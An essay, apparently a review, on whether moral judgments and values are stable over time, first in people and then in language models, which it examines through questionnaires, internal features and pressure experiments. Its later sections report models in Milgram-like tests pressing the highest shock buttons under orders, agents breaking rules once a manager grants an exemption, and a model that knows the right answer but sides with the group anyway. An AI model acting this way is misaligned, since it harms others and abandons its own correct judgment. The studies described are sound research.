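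Repeated ratings of the same dilemma correlated at 0.66 on average for the 288 people in the analysis. About half the ratings changed, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant switched between saying the agent should act and saying the agent should not. The average reversal covered 3.56 points, which is more than a small adjustment around the middle. But 46 per cent of participants never reversed a judgment.

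The correlation between young adults' value scores eight years apart also happens to be 0.66, so judgments of a single dilemma were no more stable over one week than scores on a basic value were over eight years. Value scores are more stable partly because each one averages answers to several portraits, while a judgment of one dilemma is a single answer.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong say that they replicated a 2017 study by Helzer and colleagues, who also reported a correlation of 0.66. But Helzer's team averaged each person's answers over five dilemmas before correlating them, and averaging normally raises a correlation. The two figures therefore measure slightly different things, although both show moderate stability.

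A philosopher need not worry if people change their minds for good reasons, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back for a third round. They expected a reasoned change to last, but the odds of reversing a judgment in the third round were about five times as high for people who had reversed it in the second. Scores on tests of reflective and open-minded thinking barely predicted who would change. Only about a fifth of the reversals came from the 16 per cent of participants who said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about at least one. People don't always know why they changed their minds, and the first result may partly reflect participants who were close to undecided all along. Even so, all three results suggest that most of the reversals did not come from reflection.

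*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) compared judgments about killing one person to save five with answers to items from two questionnaires about general moral principles. All three kinds of judgment were about equally stable, so the dilemmas don't seem unusually hard to judge consistently. If people's answers to single questions about principles change as much as their verdicts on cases, value scores are stable partly because they average several answers.

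The wording of a case can affect moral judgments too. Most experiments give each version to a different group, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, gave the same people different versions. Their results added support for the view that at least some moral judgments are unreliable.

### Defending an answer they never gave

Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped, provide the most striking evidence that moral opinions can change easily. In the first of these experiments, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps as they happened. Some explained their choice by citing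 features that only the rejected face had.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated current issues, such as whether it was wrong to hide immigrants whom Sweden had decided to deport.

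Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked them to turn back to the page, read three of their answers aloud and explain them. Two of the three statements had been reversed, but the participant's marks were still beside them, so someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

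Participants corrected fewer than half of the altered answers, even counting cases where they claimed only afterwards to have noticed something wrong. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Three raters who did not know the original answers estimated which view each argument supported. For accepted reversals, the raters' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed answers.

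Participants were more likely to notice a reversal when they had a strong opinion on the statement, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals when they had chosen the very end of the scale. Participants who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Politically active participants noticed more often when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles.

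Participants may have noticed the change and been too polite to mention it. Hall and colleagues reply that objecting was easy, because anyone could say they had misread the question, and many did. The last question after the experiment also invited people to claim they had noticed, so the count of corrections would be too high, if anything. Embarrassment could still explain some of the acceptances, but it is a less plausible explanation for people who argued at length and then seemed surprised when they saw the trick.

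Other participants may have trusted the paper. A person's own pen mark is good evidence of what they answered a few minutes ago, and a change from "forbidden" to "permitted" is easy to miss in a long sentence. On this reading, the experiment mainly shows that people remember their answers poorly and can find arguments for either side, as debaters do, without changing their values.

It is also uncertain whether the new opinions last. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used political statements in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote, whereas an earlier Swedish study had found one. Participants were less confident about the altered answers even when they had not noticed the alteration, which suggests that their original opinions still had some influence. In the United States, *Depolarizing American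 voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, but it claims this effect only during the experiment.

### The same ranking and a different verdict

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that if values anchor people's judgments, a person should at least judge the same scenario the same way twice. Frequent reversals would then be evidence that values do not anchor judgments. The argument works only if the person's values settle the case, but in a dilemma two of them usually conflict.

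Suppose Karin has rated self-direction slightly above security on every questionnaire for ten years. Asked about e-mail surveillance, she says it should be forbidden. A week later, after reading about a bombing, she says it should be permitted. Her ranking of the two values could still be the same, because they are so close that a news story can change her answer. If she had rated self-direction far above security, the same story would probably have made no difference.

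The experiments fit this account fairly well. Participants nearly all agreed about a kidney patient, and each gave almost the same answer every time. Only 8 per cent reversed their judgment about the surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, whereas 20 per cent did so about the gas in the chemical plant. Choice blindness over surveillance also fits, since a person who values both privacy and safety can sincerely argue for either side.

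Some of Hall's results are harder to reconcile with a fixed ranking. One general principle was that protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important for a society than promoting their welfare, and the altered version reversed this. Someone who accepts the altered version has endorsed the opposite ranking of the two values themselves. Participants failed to correct the altered principles at least as often as the altered statements about current issues.

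So a person can report the same ranking of values and still judge differently from one week to the next. But none of these studies followed both the ranking and the judgments in the same people, so they cannot show how often this happens. The kidney study came closest. After the fifth session, it asked participants to rate how much each feature had influenced them and compared these ratings with the weights that best explained their choices. The ratings and weights differed most among participants who had answered the repeated cases most consistently, although the differences between groups were only borderline statistically significant. These participants decided by very few features but reported that several others had mattered.

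## Language models on value and personality questionnaires

Young adults who filled in a value questionnaire over eight years ranked their values in much the same order. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave the same questionnaire to 21 language models in *Stick to your Role!* and concluded that models playing a character were less stable than people. Whether that follows depends on what we treat as the equivalent of a person when a model answers.

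### What counts as a person

Rank-order stability needs a group, and with models researchers can form one in at least three ways.

| The "person" is | The group is | High rank-order stability means that |
|---|---|---|
| a model | other models | models keep their order on a value when the context changes |
| a character | other characters played by the same model | the model keeps its characters distinct |
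| a conversation | other conversations with the same model | differences between conversations last as they go on |

Only the first of these compares models with one another, as studies of people compare individuals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, describes an earlier test of this kind, ValuePortrait, in which 44 models rated how well each of 520 replies to users' questions matched their own thoughts. Models that endorsed one reply expressing a value more strongly than other models did also tended to endorse the other replies expressing it more strongly. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items on a scale agree, ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, out of a maximum of 1. But alpha rises with the number of items, just as averaging raised the correlations between honesty tests, so a model's answer to one item may still be a poor guide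 to its answer to another.

*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen et al., 2024) treated each conversation with a model as one survey respondent. The researchers gave each of six models, including GPT-4, all 57 items of a value questionnaire in one conversation, repeated this many times, and compared the results with answers from 53,472 people. In people, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise and fall together. With plain instructions, the models' answers across conversations did not resemble those of a human population. They came much closer when the prompt told the model to answer as somebody with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws.

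In that version, the differences between the "people" come from the prompt, and the model supplies the pattern of which values go together. The result shows that a model's answers can be coherent within a conversation, but not that they would favour the same values in the next one.

Ipsative stability needs no group, so it is the easiest measure to apply to a single model.

### Tolkien's characters after a chat about chess

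Kovač and his colleagues used both measures. For rank-order stability, they followed this procedure:

1. They told a model to play a character. One group consisted of 60 characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth, such as Gandalf, and another of 50 real-world figures.
2. A second copy of the model played a human user and talked with the first about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess.
3. After three messages, the researchers inserted an item from the Portrait Values Questionnaire as the user's next message. They did this separately for each of the 40 items, always from the same point in the conversation, so that no answer could influence another.
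4. For each value, they correlated the characters' scores after one topic with their scores after another, then averaged over all the pairs of topics and all ten values.

To measure ipsative stability, the researchers also tested the models without a character, and correlated the order of a model's ten values after one topic with the order after another. The table shows the two models that did best overall, alongside figures they took from long-term studies of people.

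| Who answered | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as Tolkien's characters | 0.43 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct as real-world figures | 0.50 | – |
| Qwen-72B as Tolkien's characters | 0.24 | – |
| Qwen-72B as real-world figures | 0.46 | – |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct without a character | – | 0.84 |
| Qwen-72B without a character | – | 0.73 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
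| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

No model playing characters reached either human figure for rank-order stability. A stability of 0.43 means that if we pick two of the characters at random, the one who cares more about a value after one conversation has about a 64 per cent chance of also caring more about it after another. The equivalent figure for the young adults over eight years is 73 per cent.

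Rank-order stability fell in longer conversations. Mixtral's score on Tolkien's characters dropped from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, which makes the order of two characters only slightly more predictable than a coin toss. Its ipsative stability stayed high, but Kovač and colleagues found that the characters had drifted towards the same profile. If Gandalf and Saruman both come to put benevolence first and power last, each has a steady order of values, but the small remaining differences between them are mostly noise.

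They also tested how the characters behaved. In one task, a character could give a beggar between 0 and 10 coins, and the best model's rank-order stability was 0.31. In another, a character found somebody's bag and could steal or return it, and no model's stability exceeded 0.16. Characters who scored higher on benevolence tended to give more coins, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral. That is weak, but people's benevolence scores are also only marginally related to their behaviour.

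### Did the comparison favour the models?

Kovač and colleagues argue that their comparison favoured the models. The people were retested after years, while the models were only tested across different conversation topics. The models were also playing well-known characters, whose values should be steadier than those of the children and 20-year-olds in the human samples. The researchers therefore conclude that a model that scores lower than people has less stable values, but that a higher score would not show that a model's values are more stable.

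The human figures measure stability over time, whereas the model figures measure the effect of a change of context, and Mischel and Peake's study of students showed that stability over time does not guarantee stability across contexts. Still, the changes of context were mild. A chat about chess should hardly affect what most people say about tradition or power, and people's answers after five such chats would probably correlate at more than 0.66. So the first reason is plausible, although a long-term study cannot confirm it.

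The second reason is mistaken. The experiment measured how steadily a model imitates Gandalf, not how steady his values are, though they may well be steadier than a 20-year-old's. The young adults were answering as themselves. A closer human equivalent would be one actor who plays 60 characters in turn and answers a questionnaire as each of them after various conversations. An actor who had forgotten the minor characters would do badly, whatever her own values were.

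A model with firm values of its own might do worse on this test. Kovač and his colleagues suspect that training models to behave well makes them less able to play villains. If so, the drift of all the characters towards one profile is partly a sign of stability in the underlying model. The procedure also put models at a disadvantage because they answered each item without seeing their other answers, while people who answer 40 items in one sitting can keep their answers consistent.

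When given no character to play, Mixtral and Qwen-72B had higher ipsative stability than both groups of people, and Zephyr fell between the two groups at 0.62. Other models scored far lower, such as the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMa-2 at 0.17. Some of this stability is less impressive than it looks, because a model trained on human text could score well by repeating the order of values that most people share.

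Even so, the claim that models were less stable than people holds only for models that were playing a role or were among the weaker ones of the time.

In the same test, every model that had received further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation was more stable than the version without that training. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, repeatedly gave personality questionnaires to six models before and after such training. The trained versions also gave steadier answers on five of six traits. These models had no memory of earlier sessions, so memories of a continuous life cannot explain the steadier answers. Part of the gain may be that trained models are better at answering questionnaires.

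### Newer models and a larger test

The models in the 2024 study are now old. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, tested 106 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 150,000 queries each. Every query described somebody's circumstances and asked a question about values. The circumstances varied across five levels each of economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy, giving 625 combinations.

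Newer models were not always steadier. The spread of a model's answers was 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.150 for GPT-5 and 0.128 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.099 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the prompts gave the model a person's circumstances to take on, so a wide spread might mean that it adapted its answers to the person described, which is a strength if the goal is to simulate different people faithfully. The results also can't be compared directly with the human correlations of 0.66 and 0.59, because the study measured spread and distance.

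Zhang and colleagues compare the models with people from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country. The comparison mixes up two kinds of variation, because a model's spread comes from the same model answering many times, while a country's comes from different people answering once each. People in a country would differ from one another even if each person's values were completely fixed.

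Changing the described circumstances had the largest effect on the values of power, stimulation and hedonism, and hardly affected universalism and benevolence. When models reasoned step by step before answering, their overall sensitivity to the circumstances fell by about 12 per cent, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13 per cent.

Successive releases from the same model family also had different value profiles. A model's parameters stay fixed between releases, so a new release is the closest equivalent to a person growing older. Comparing releases would therefore be a better counterpart to following people from age 20 to 28 than changing the topic of a conversation with one model.

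### Rewording, moving house and losing a job

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave personality questionnaires to both people and models, in the original wording and in reworded versions. They could therefore compare the two groups without relying on human figures from studies with a different design. The models' scores varied more between attempts than people's did, and the models' answers were highly sensitive to wording. The researchers propose that a model's personality is spread across possible inputs, so that each input brings out part of it.

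This is more direct evidence that models describe themselves less consistently than people do, though two differences between the groups probably exaggerate the gap. People may remember their earlier answers, which a model in a new conversation cannot do. Developers and researchers can also adjust how randomly a model chooses words, so its variability partly reflects a setting. Neither difference explains the effect of rewording, because a person who understands two versions of an item should answer them alike even without remembering the first.

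In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the situation instead of the wording. They gave models a standard questionnaire on the five broad traits, scored up to 60 points per trait, before and after describing one of 12 contexts. Six were places, such as a bar, a campus or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. The study covered four models and two agent systems, which are programs that give a model extra instructions and let it work through a task in steps.

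Without a context, the models' scores hardly changed over five trials. When the context was a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, rose by 11.6. Places usually had smaller effects on this model, such as a drop of about 2 points in conscientiousness. But AutoGen, an agent system that ran on GPT-4o-mini, scored nearly 20 points lower on conscientiousness in several places. So the same parameters can look stable or erratic depending on the software around them, and the "person" could also be the whole system that a user deals with.

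How this compares with people is less clear. In the tables, places changed the models much less than they changed humans (an average coefficient of 0.016 for GPT-4o-mini in a bar, against 0.795), while divorce changed Gemini 2.0 Flash far more than it changed humans (6.271 against 0.051). These coefficients are hard to reconcile with the changes in points. For Claude Sonnet 4, Yu and colleagues report in the text that two traits dropped by more than 12 points after divorce, but the coefficient in the table is only 0.071. They call the human comparison qualitative.

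The studies also differed in that the people had actually married, divorced or lost a job, while the models had only read a sentence saying that this had happened to them and an instruction to take it into account. Many people would report more anxiety if a psychologist asked them to answer as though they had just divorced, but the psychologist would not conclude that their personalities were unstable.

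In a further experiment, Yu and his colleagues assigned GPT-4o-mini a high, medium or low level of each trait. The model followed these instructions closely, scoring about 53, 35 and 21 on extraversion. Adding a divorce to the prompt then lowered extraversion by 3.28 points when the assigned level was high and raised it by 0.67 when the level was low. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the assigned personality limits how far a trait can move. A simpler explanation is that any extra text slightly weakens the original instruction, so extreme scores move back towards the middle.

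### Do models act as they describe themselves?

The questionnaires so far measure what models say. *STONIC* (2026), a proposal for measuring models' values, distinguishes recognising a value from preferring it. A model may know which answers a kind person would give and produce them without behaving kindly anywhere else.

Han and colleagues tested the link between self-description and behaviour in 12 models with five measures:

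- **Risk:** how many of 32 cards the model turns over when good cards earn points and bad ones cost them
- **Bias:** how strongly it pairs names from different social groups with good or bad words
- **Calibration:** whether its confidence in its answers matches how often they are right
- **Self-consistency:** whether it reports the same confidence when it looks at an answer again
- **Conformity:** whether it changes its view on a moral dilemma after a user disagrees

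They then checked whether a model's questionnaire scores predicted its behaviour in the same direction as research has found in people. Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those matched the human direction, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. This share was higher for larger models, at 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 for GPT-4o and 82 for the largest Qwen model, but only the Qwen result was reliably above chance.

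This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the unit of analysis is again the problem. Studies of people compare the behaviour of those who score higher on a trait with that of those who score lower. Han and his colleagues instead analysed each model separately, using 27 runs with different instructions, levels of randomness and repetitions, so they tested whether the same model behaved differently when it described itself as slightly more agreeable. Most of that variation may be noise, and there is no reason to expect noise in a questionnaire to predict behaviour in a separate task. If one woman filled in a questionnaire 27 times, the small differences between her answers would probably predict very little about her either.

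Their other experiment avoids this weakness because it deliberately changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told models to be agreeable, the instruction was easy to detect from the questionnaire answers but barely detectable from how much the models conformed, and the effect on conformity depended on the instruction's wording. Telling models to be self-controlled also changed their questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on their risk-taking.

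People's self-descriptions last for years while their behaviour changes with the situation, but here the self-descriptions changed easily and the behaviour barely did. *GYROval*'s survey of earlier work includes another result of this kind. For both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the values revealed in responses were more consistent across five contexts than the values the models stated. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 for revealed values and 0.550 for stated ones, and GPT-4o scored 0.692 and 0.629.

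These two results are a reason to doubt that a model with unstable questionnaire answers must also behave erratically. The evidence is limited, though, because it covers only a handful of models, and a model whose behaviour doesn't change when it is told to be agreeable may still be inconsistent in other ways.

### Trait features inside a model

In a model, unlike in a person, researchers can also look for a trait directly in the internal activity that produces an answer. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter model in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

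For each of the five broad traits, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to the same situations, one typical of people high on the trait and one of people low on it. They then looked for features active much more often for one kind of reaction than the other. The feature they chose for conscientiousness, for example, was active for 347 of the 500 high-conscientiousness reactions and 31 of the low ones. When they reworded all the pairs, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature seems to respond to meaning more than to particular words.

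They then turned each feature up or down while the model answered. If *h* is the model's internal state at one layer and *w* is the direction that corresponds to the feature, the altered state is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\varphi\,w$$

Here φ is the feature's highest recorded activation, which sets the scale, and α is 1 to turn the feature up or −1 to turn it down. The researchers tested the adjusted model on a separate set of everyday situations in which it had to advise a user. The table shows how often it chose advice typical of someone high on the trait.

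| Trait | Turned down | Unchanged | Turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Neuroticism | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Openness | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.544 |

All five traits moved in the expected direction, though openness moved only slightly. At least 94 per cent of the answers remained coherent and usable. The same adjustments affected other social tasks in ways that resemble human personality. Increasing extraversion, for instance, improved the model's expressive skill but made it worse at managing details.

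This shows that a single internal feature can influence average behaviour across many situations, which is stronger evidence than a changed questionnaire score. It does not show that the model has a stable disposition when nobody adjusts it. Similarly, alcohol makes most people more talkative in many settings, but that doesn't tell us whether a particular person is consistently talkative when sober. An average can also rise because advice changed a lot in some situations and not at all in others.

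Researchers could test for a disposition by recording how strongly the feature is active in several unaltered models in one set of situations, then checking whether this predicts which models give more extraverted advice in another set. This would measure cross-situational consistency, with models in place of people.

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect a more complicated pattern. They told two 8-billion-parameter models to answer questions on 30 topics as somebody high or low on a trait, and identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the high and low roles. Within a single trait, these neurons varied so much by topic that the most distant topics differed about as much as different traits did, but questions on the same topic produced similar activity. The researchers compare this pattern with people's if–then profiles.

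The evidence for this comparison is weaker than it looks. Thirty topics make 435 pairs and five traits make only ten, so the largest distance between topics will be large partly by chance. Questions on one topic also share vocabulary and subject matter, which could make the model's internal activity similar whatever personality it was playing. Wei and colleagues showed the clusters using a method that picks out whichever view of the data best separates groups already labelled by topic. A model would show a profile like those of the children at the summer camp only if its pattern over topics recurred on new questions and differed from other models' patterns.

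## Situational pressure applied to language models

Researchers have also tested language models the way social psychologists tested people, by changing the situation and recording what the model does. Irrelevant stories, insistent experimenters and unanimous groups all change some models' answers. It is hard to say whether models yield to pressure more easily than people do, because most models' training data probably describes the famous experiments, and few researchers have given people the same tests.

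### Irrelevant stories before a moral question

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on situationist experiments that exposed people to baking smells and lawnmower noise. They asked whether equally irrelevant material would change a language model's moral choices. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, each set divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. A pleasant text describes a slow Saturday breakfast, a neutral one describes brushing out a stiff hairdo after a party, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk grabbing your sleeve at a railway station. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

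They placed this material before questions from three datasets:

- **MoralChoice:** 1,367 short scenarios with two possible actions. About half are clear-cut, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The rest are dilemmas, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide.
- **Norm Bank:** 500 everyday actions, which the model had to call good, acceptable or wrong.
- **r/AITA:** 250 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault.

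Four models from different families answered the questions. Three were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth was OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1.

A model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers could read off how likely it was to choose each action instead of asking it many times. For scenarios in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it, they calculated

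$$\frac{p(\text{rule-following})}{p(\text{rule-following}) + p(\text{rule-violating})}$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to helping the victim, 0.15 to ignoring him, and 0.25 to other replies. The measure is 0.60 divided by 0.75 (0.60 + 0.15), or 0.80. Shaw and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the two options the second time, and averaged the results. The table shows the averages for clear-cut cases as percentages.

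| Model | No text | Pleasant text | Neutral text | Unpleasant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

Unpleasant texts lowered Llama's score by 29.7 percentage points. (Shaw and colleagues report an average drop of over 30 because they averaged over moral rules instead of scenarios.) Neutral texts, such as a story about brushing hair, lowered it by 20.5 points, so more than two thirds of the drop from unpleasant texts was not due to emotion. A model this small may simply process a question less well when a long paragraph comes before it.

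Qwen's results are better evidence that the emotional content matters. Its score rose slightly after neutral texts but was 12.7 points lower after unpleasant ones, so length alone cannot explain the drop.

Unpleasant texts hardly changed GPT-4.1's judgments. In the dilemmas, it scored 70.9 without a text and 70.0 after an unpleasant one. That difference was not significant, but the slightly larger one between neutral and unpleasant texts was. In clear-cut cases, its score fell from 99.8 to 98.8, a statistically significant but tiny drop. Its verdicts on the forum posts did not differ significantly after unpleasant texts compared with no text. On Norm Bank, it judged actions wrong 29.0 per cent of the time without a text, 32.8 per cent after unpleasant texts and 35.5 per cent after neutral ones, so unpleasantness did not cause the increase.

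Qwen blamed the person who had written a forum post 48.5 per cent of the time when it read no other text first, 22.1 per cent after neutral texts and 12.4 per cent after unpleasant ones. These results also don't fit the simple explanation that bad moods make models harsher. The images had much weaker effects than the texts, and lowered the scores of the two models that saw them by at most 1.1 points.

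### Whose mood?

The texts use "you" for the model, and the question is what "you" would do later. A model could reasonably take this as a story about a person and predict how that person will behave. Qwen sometimes did this when it reasoned before answering. In one case, it considered that a bad experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. If unpleasant surroundings make people less helpful, as the lawnmower experiment suggests, a model that chooses the less helpful action is making a sensible prediction about people. Such a prediction would not mean that the model's own values are unstable, but it would still be a problem for a user who wanted moral advice.

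The wording of the prompt strongly affected Qwen's score. Unpleasant texts lowered it by 11.9 points under the normal instructions, but by only 1.8 when the researchers told the model to ignore morally irrelevant context. In a smaller test of 50 scenarios, reasoning before answering cut the drop from 7.4 points to 1.2. The instruction to ignore irrelevant context slightly increased the drop in Llama and Gemma, so Shaw and colleagues conclude that the biases are deeply embedded, but that conclusion seems too strong for Qwen.

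Three of the four models are far smaller than the leading ones, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Results for Llama-3.2-3B are therefore a poor guide to how a current frontier model would behave. Model size had no consistent effect within families, so we can't safely extrapolate from the small models in either direction.

One advantage of this design over the classic human experiments is that every model answered the same questions in every condition. On clear-cut cases, GPT-4.1 scored highest and Llama lowest both without a text and after unpleasant texts, while Qwen and Gemma swapped places. The order of the models was fairly stable even though one model's score fell by 30 points. Four models are too few to conclude much, but a larger group would let researchers measure cross-situational consistency, which Milgram's design did not allow.

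### Milgram's procedure with a model as the teacher

Early attempts to repeat Milgram's experiment used a model to simulate people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave a model from the GPT-3 era a document presented as a record of a named participant's actions, and had it write what the participant did at each shock level. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the highest level, compared with 26 of 40 in Milgram's first experiment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was meant to measure how well the model predicts people, and it provides almost no evidence about what the model itself would do if given the orders.

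The later study *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024) shows how much a model's behavior depends on the personality it is told to adopt. GPT-4o withdrew at an average shock level of 29.4 with no personality instructions and 5.5 when told to be highly agreeable, but continued to 33.9 when told to be disagreeable. The corresponding levels for DeepSeek V3 were 33.4, 24.7 and 35.4. The study concludes that all the models it tested failed to behave in line with their assigned personalities in this setting.

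In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) tested the obedience of models themselves. Eleven open-weight models played the teacher, while a simple program played the experimenter and the learner. The shock buttons ran from 1 to 12. The experimenter answered each refusal with a firmer prod, up to five times, and the next refusal ended the session. The researchers ran 30 sessions per model in each of eight conditions, and most models reached or came close to the last button. Some expressed distress but continued, as Milgram's participants had.

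Some of this compliance has no human equivalent. Each reply had to begin with a fixed word for pressing or refusing. If a model refused in ordinary prose instead, the software discarded the reply and asked again, and the model might then press. The researchers conclude that this can turn an intended refusal into compliance. In such cases, the result partly reflects the software around the model, as it did with the agent systems that took personality questionnaires.

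The models also complied more readily when the software deleted their earlier comments and left only a list of actions. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that a long run of presses makes another press the most likely continuation, however much the learner is suffering. This would explain why a record of the model's own objections helps it stop. Milgram's participants also moved up in small steps, and each shock made it harder to say why the next one was different. But the similar behavior could have different causes in people and models.

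Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, describes a similar experiment in a July 2026 Calcalist interview, *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*. His team tested agents running on several models, including two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi. The agent went to 450 volts in 79 per cent of 80 runs. Afterwards the agents rated higher shocks as less moral than lower ones.

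The 79 per cent obedience rate isn't comparable with Milgram's 65 per cent. If a model refused because it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine that it was human, so it was then being asked to play a role. The 80 runs also came from a few models rather than 80 individuals. Each model could have been highly consistent and the total still the same, if most obeyed every time and one nearly always refused.

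*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether agents followed a rule when breaking it carried a fine. Compliance dropped sharply in every model when a manager claimed to authorise an exemption or when the board had ordered cost cuts. Whether Gemini broke the rule also depended on the size of the fine. Grok and DeepSeek often broke the rule when its verb made it weaker than a direct command, while Llama 4 and two other models followed it almost regardless of the verb.

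These differences would count as if–then profiles only if they recurred in new scenarios. A manager's permission is morally relevant, since an employee might reasonably believe that the manager can grant an exemption. Giving way to the manager is therefore weaker evidence of unstable values than giving way after reading about a bad smell.

### Agreeing with a unanimous group

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched another in length after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group on about 37 per cent of these trials, although the right answer was obvious.

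Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted this for six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They replaced the lines with sentences that had a word missing, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked a model to fill in the blank 100 times, to find out which words it preferred.
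2. They offered it a choice of words 100 times and counted how often it chose each.
3. They repeated the choice, but the prompt now listed the answers of up to ten other participants. All of them had chosen the less popular of the two words under comparison.

If a model chose a word 20 times out of 100 on its own and 69 times after seeing the group's answers, its shift was 49 percentage points. The table gives the average shifts when there were ten other participants and the alternative was the model's favourite word.

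| The group's word | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 points |
| A word it never wrote, close in meaning to its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it never wrote, with some overlap in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it never wrote, with a very different meaning | 0 points |

The models varied a good deal. When the group chose another of the model's own words, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted by 33 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 73. The average shift grew with the number of other participants up to about five, then levelled off. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou find this surprising, but Asch found that the effect levelled off in people too, with about three others.

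The study shows that frontier models conform, but mainly where conforming is reasonable. If two adjectives both suit a sentence, it is reasonable to choose the one that ten other people chose. The last row is closest to Asch's line test because the group's answer is furthest from the model's own judgment. The models did not shift their answers at all in that case. The study also used sentences with no moral content and did not test people.

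The researchers suggest that someone could lead a model far from its original answer through a series of small, plausible steps. They did not test this, but Milgram's results are a reason to take the idea seriously.

### When the model has read about the experiment

A model's training text includes many descriptions of Milgram's and Asch's experiments, usually with the results. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gives three possible explanations for why a model might go along with a wrong majority. The model may be susceptible to group pressure in general, it may have recognised the experiment and be doing what a participant is supposed to do, or it may be repeating the percentages it has read. A model's refusal to conform is just as hard to interpret, because textbooks also make clear which behaviour readers should admire.

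Bose tried to separate these explanations by running each experiment in four versions. He either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task, and used either the textbook material or newly invented content with the same structure. For the Asch test, the invented content used strings of symbols instead of lines. The table shows how often gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreed with the wrong majority in 120 trials of each version.

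| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| Invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |

The model showed no general tendency to conform to a group on this task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model often gave the correct answer in its explanation and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. Two Llama models conformed in less than 1 per cent of trials in all four versions. The zero conformity rates fit Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's finding that models did not move towards an answer far from their own.

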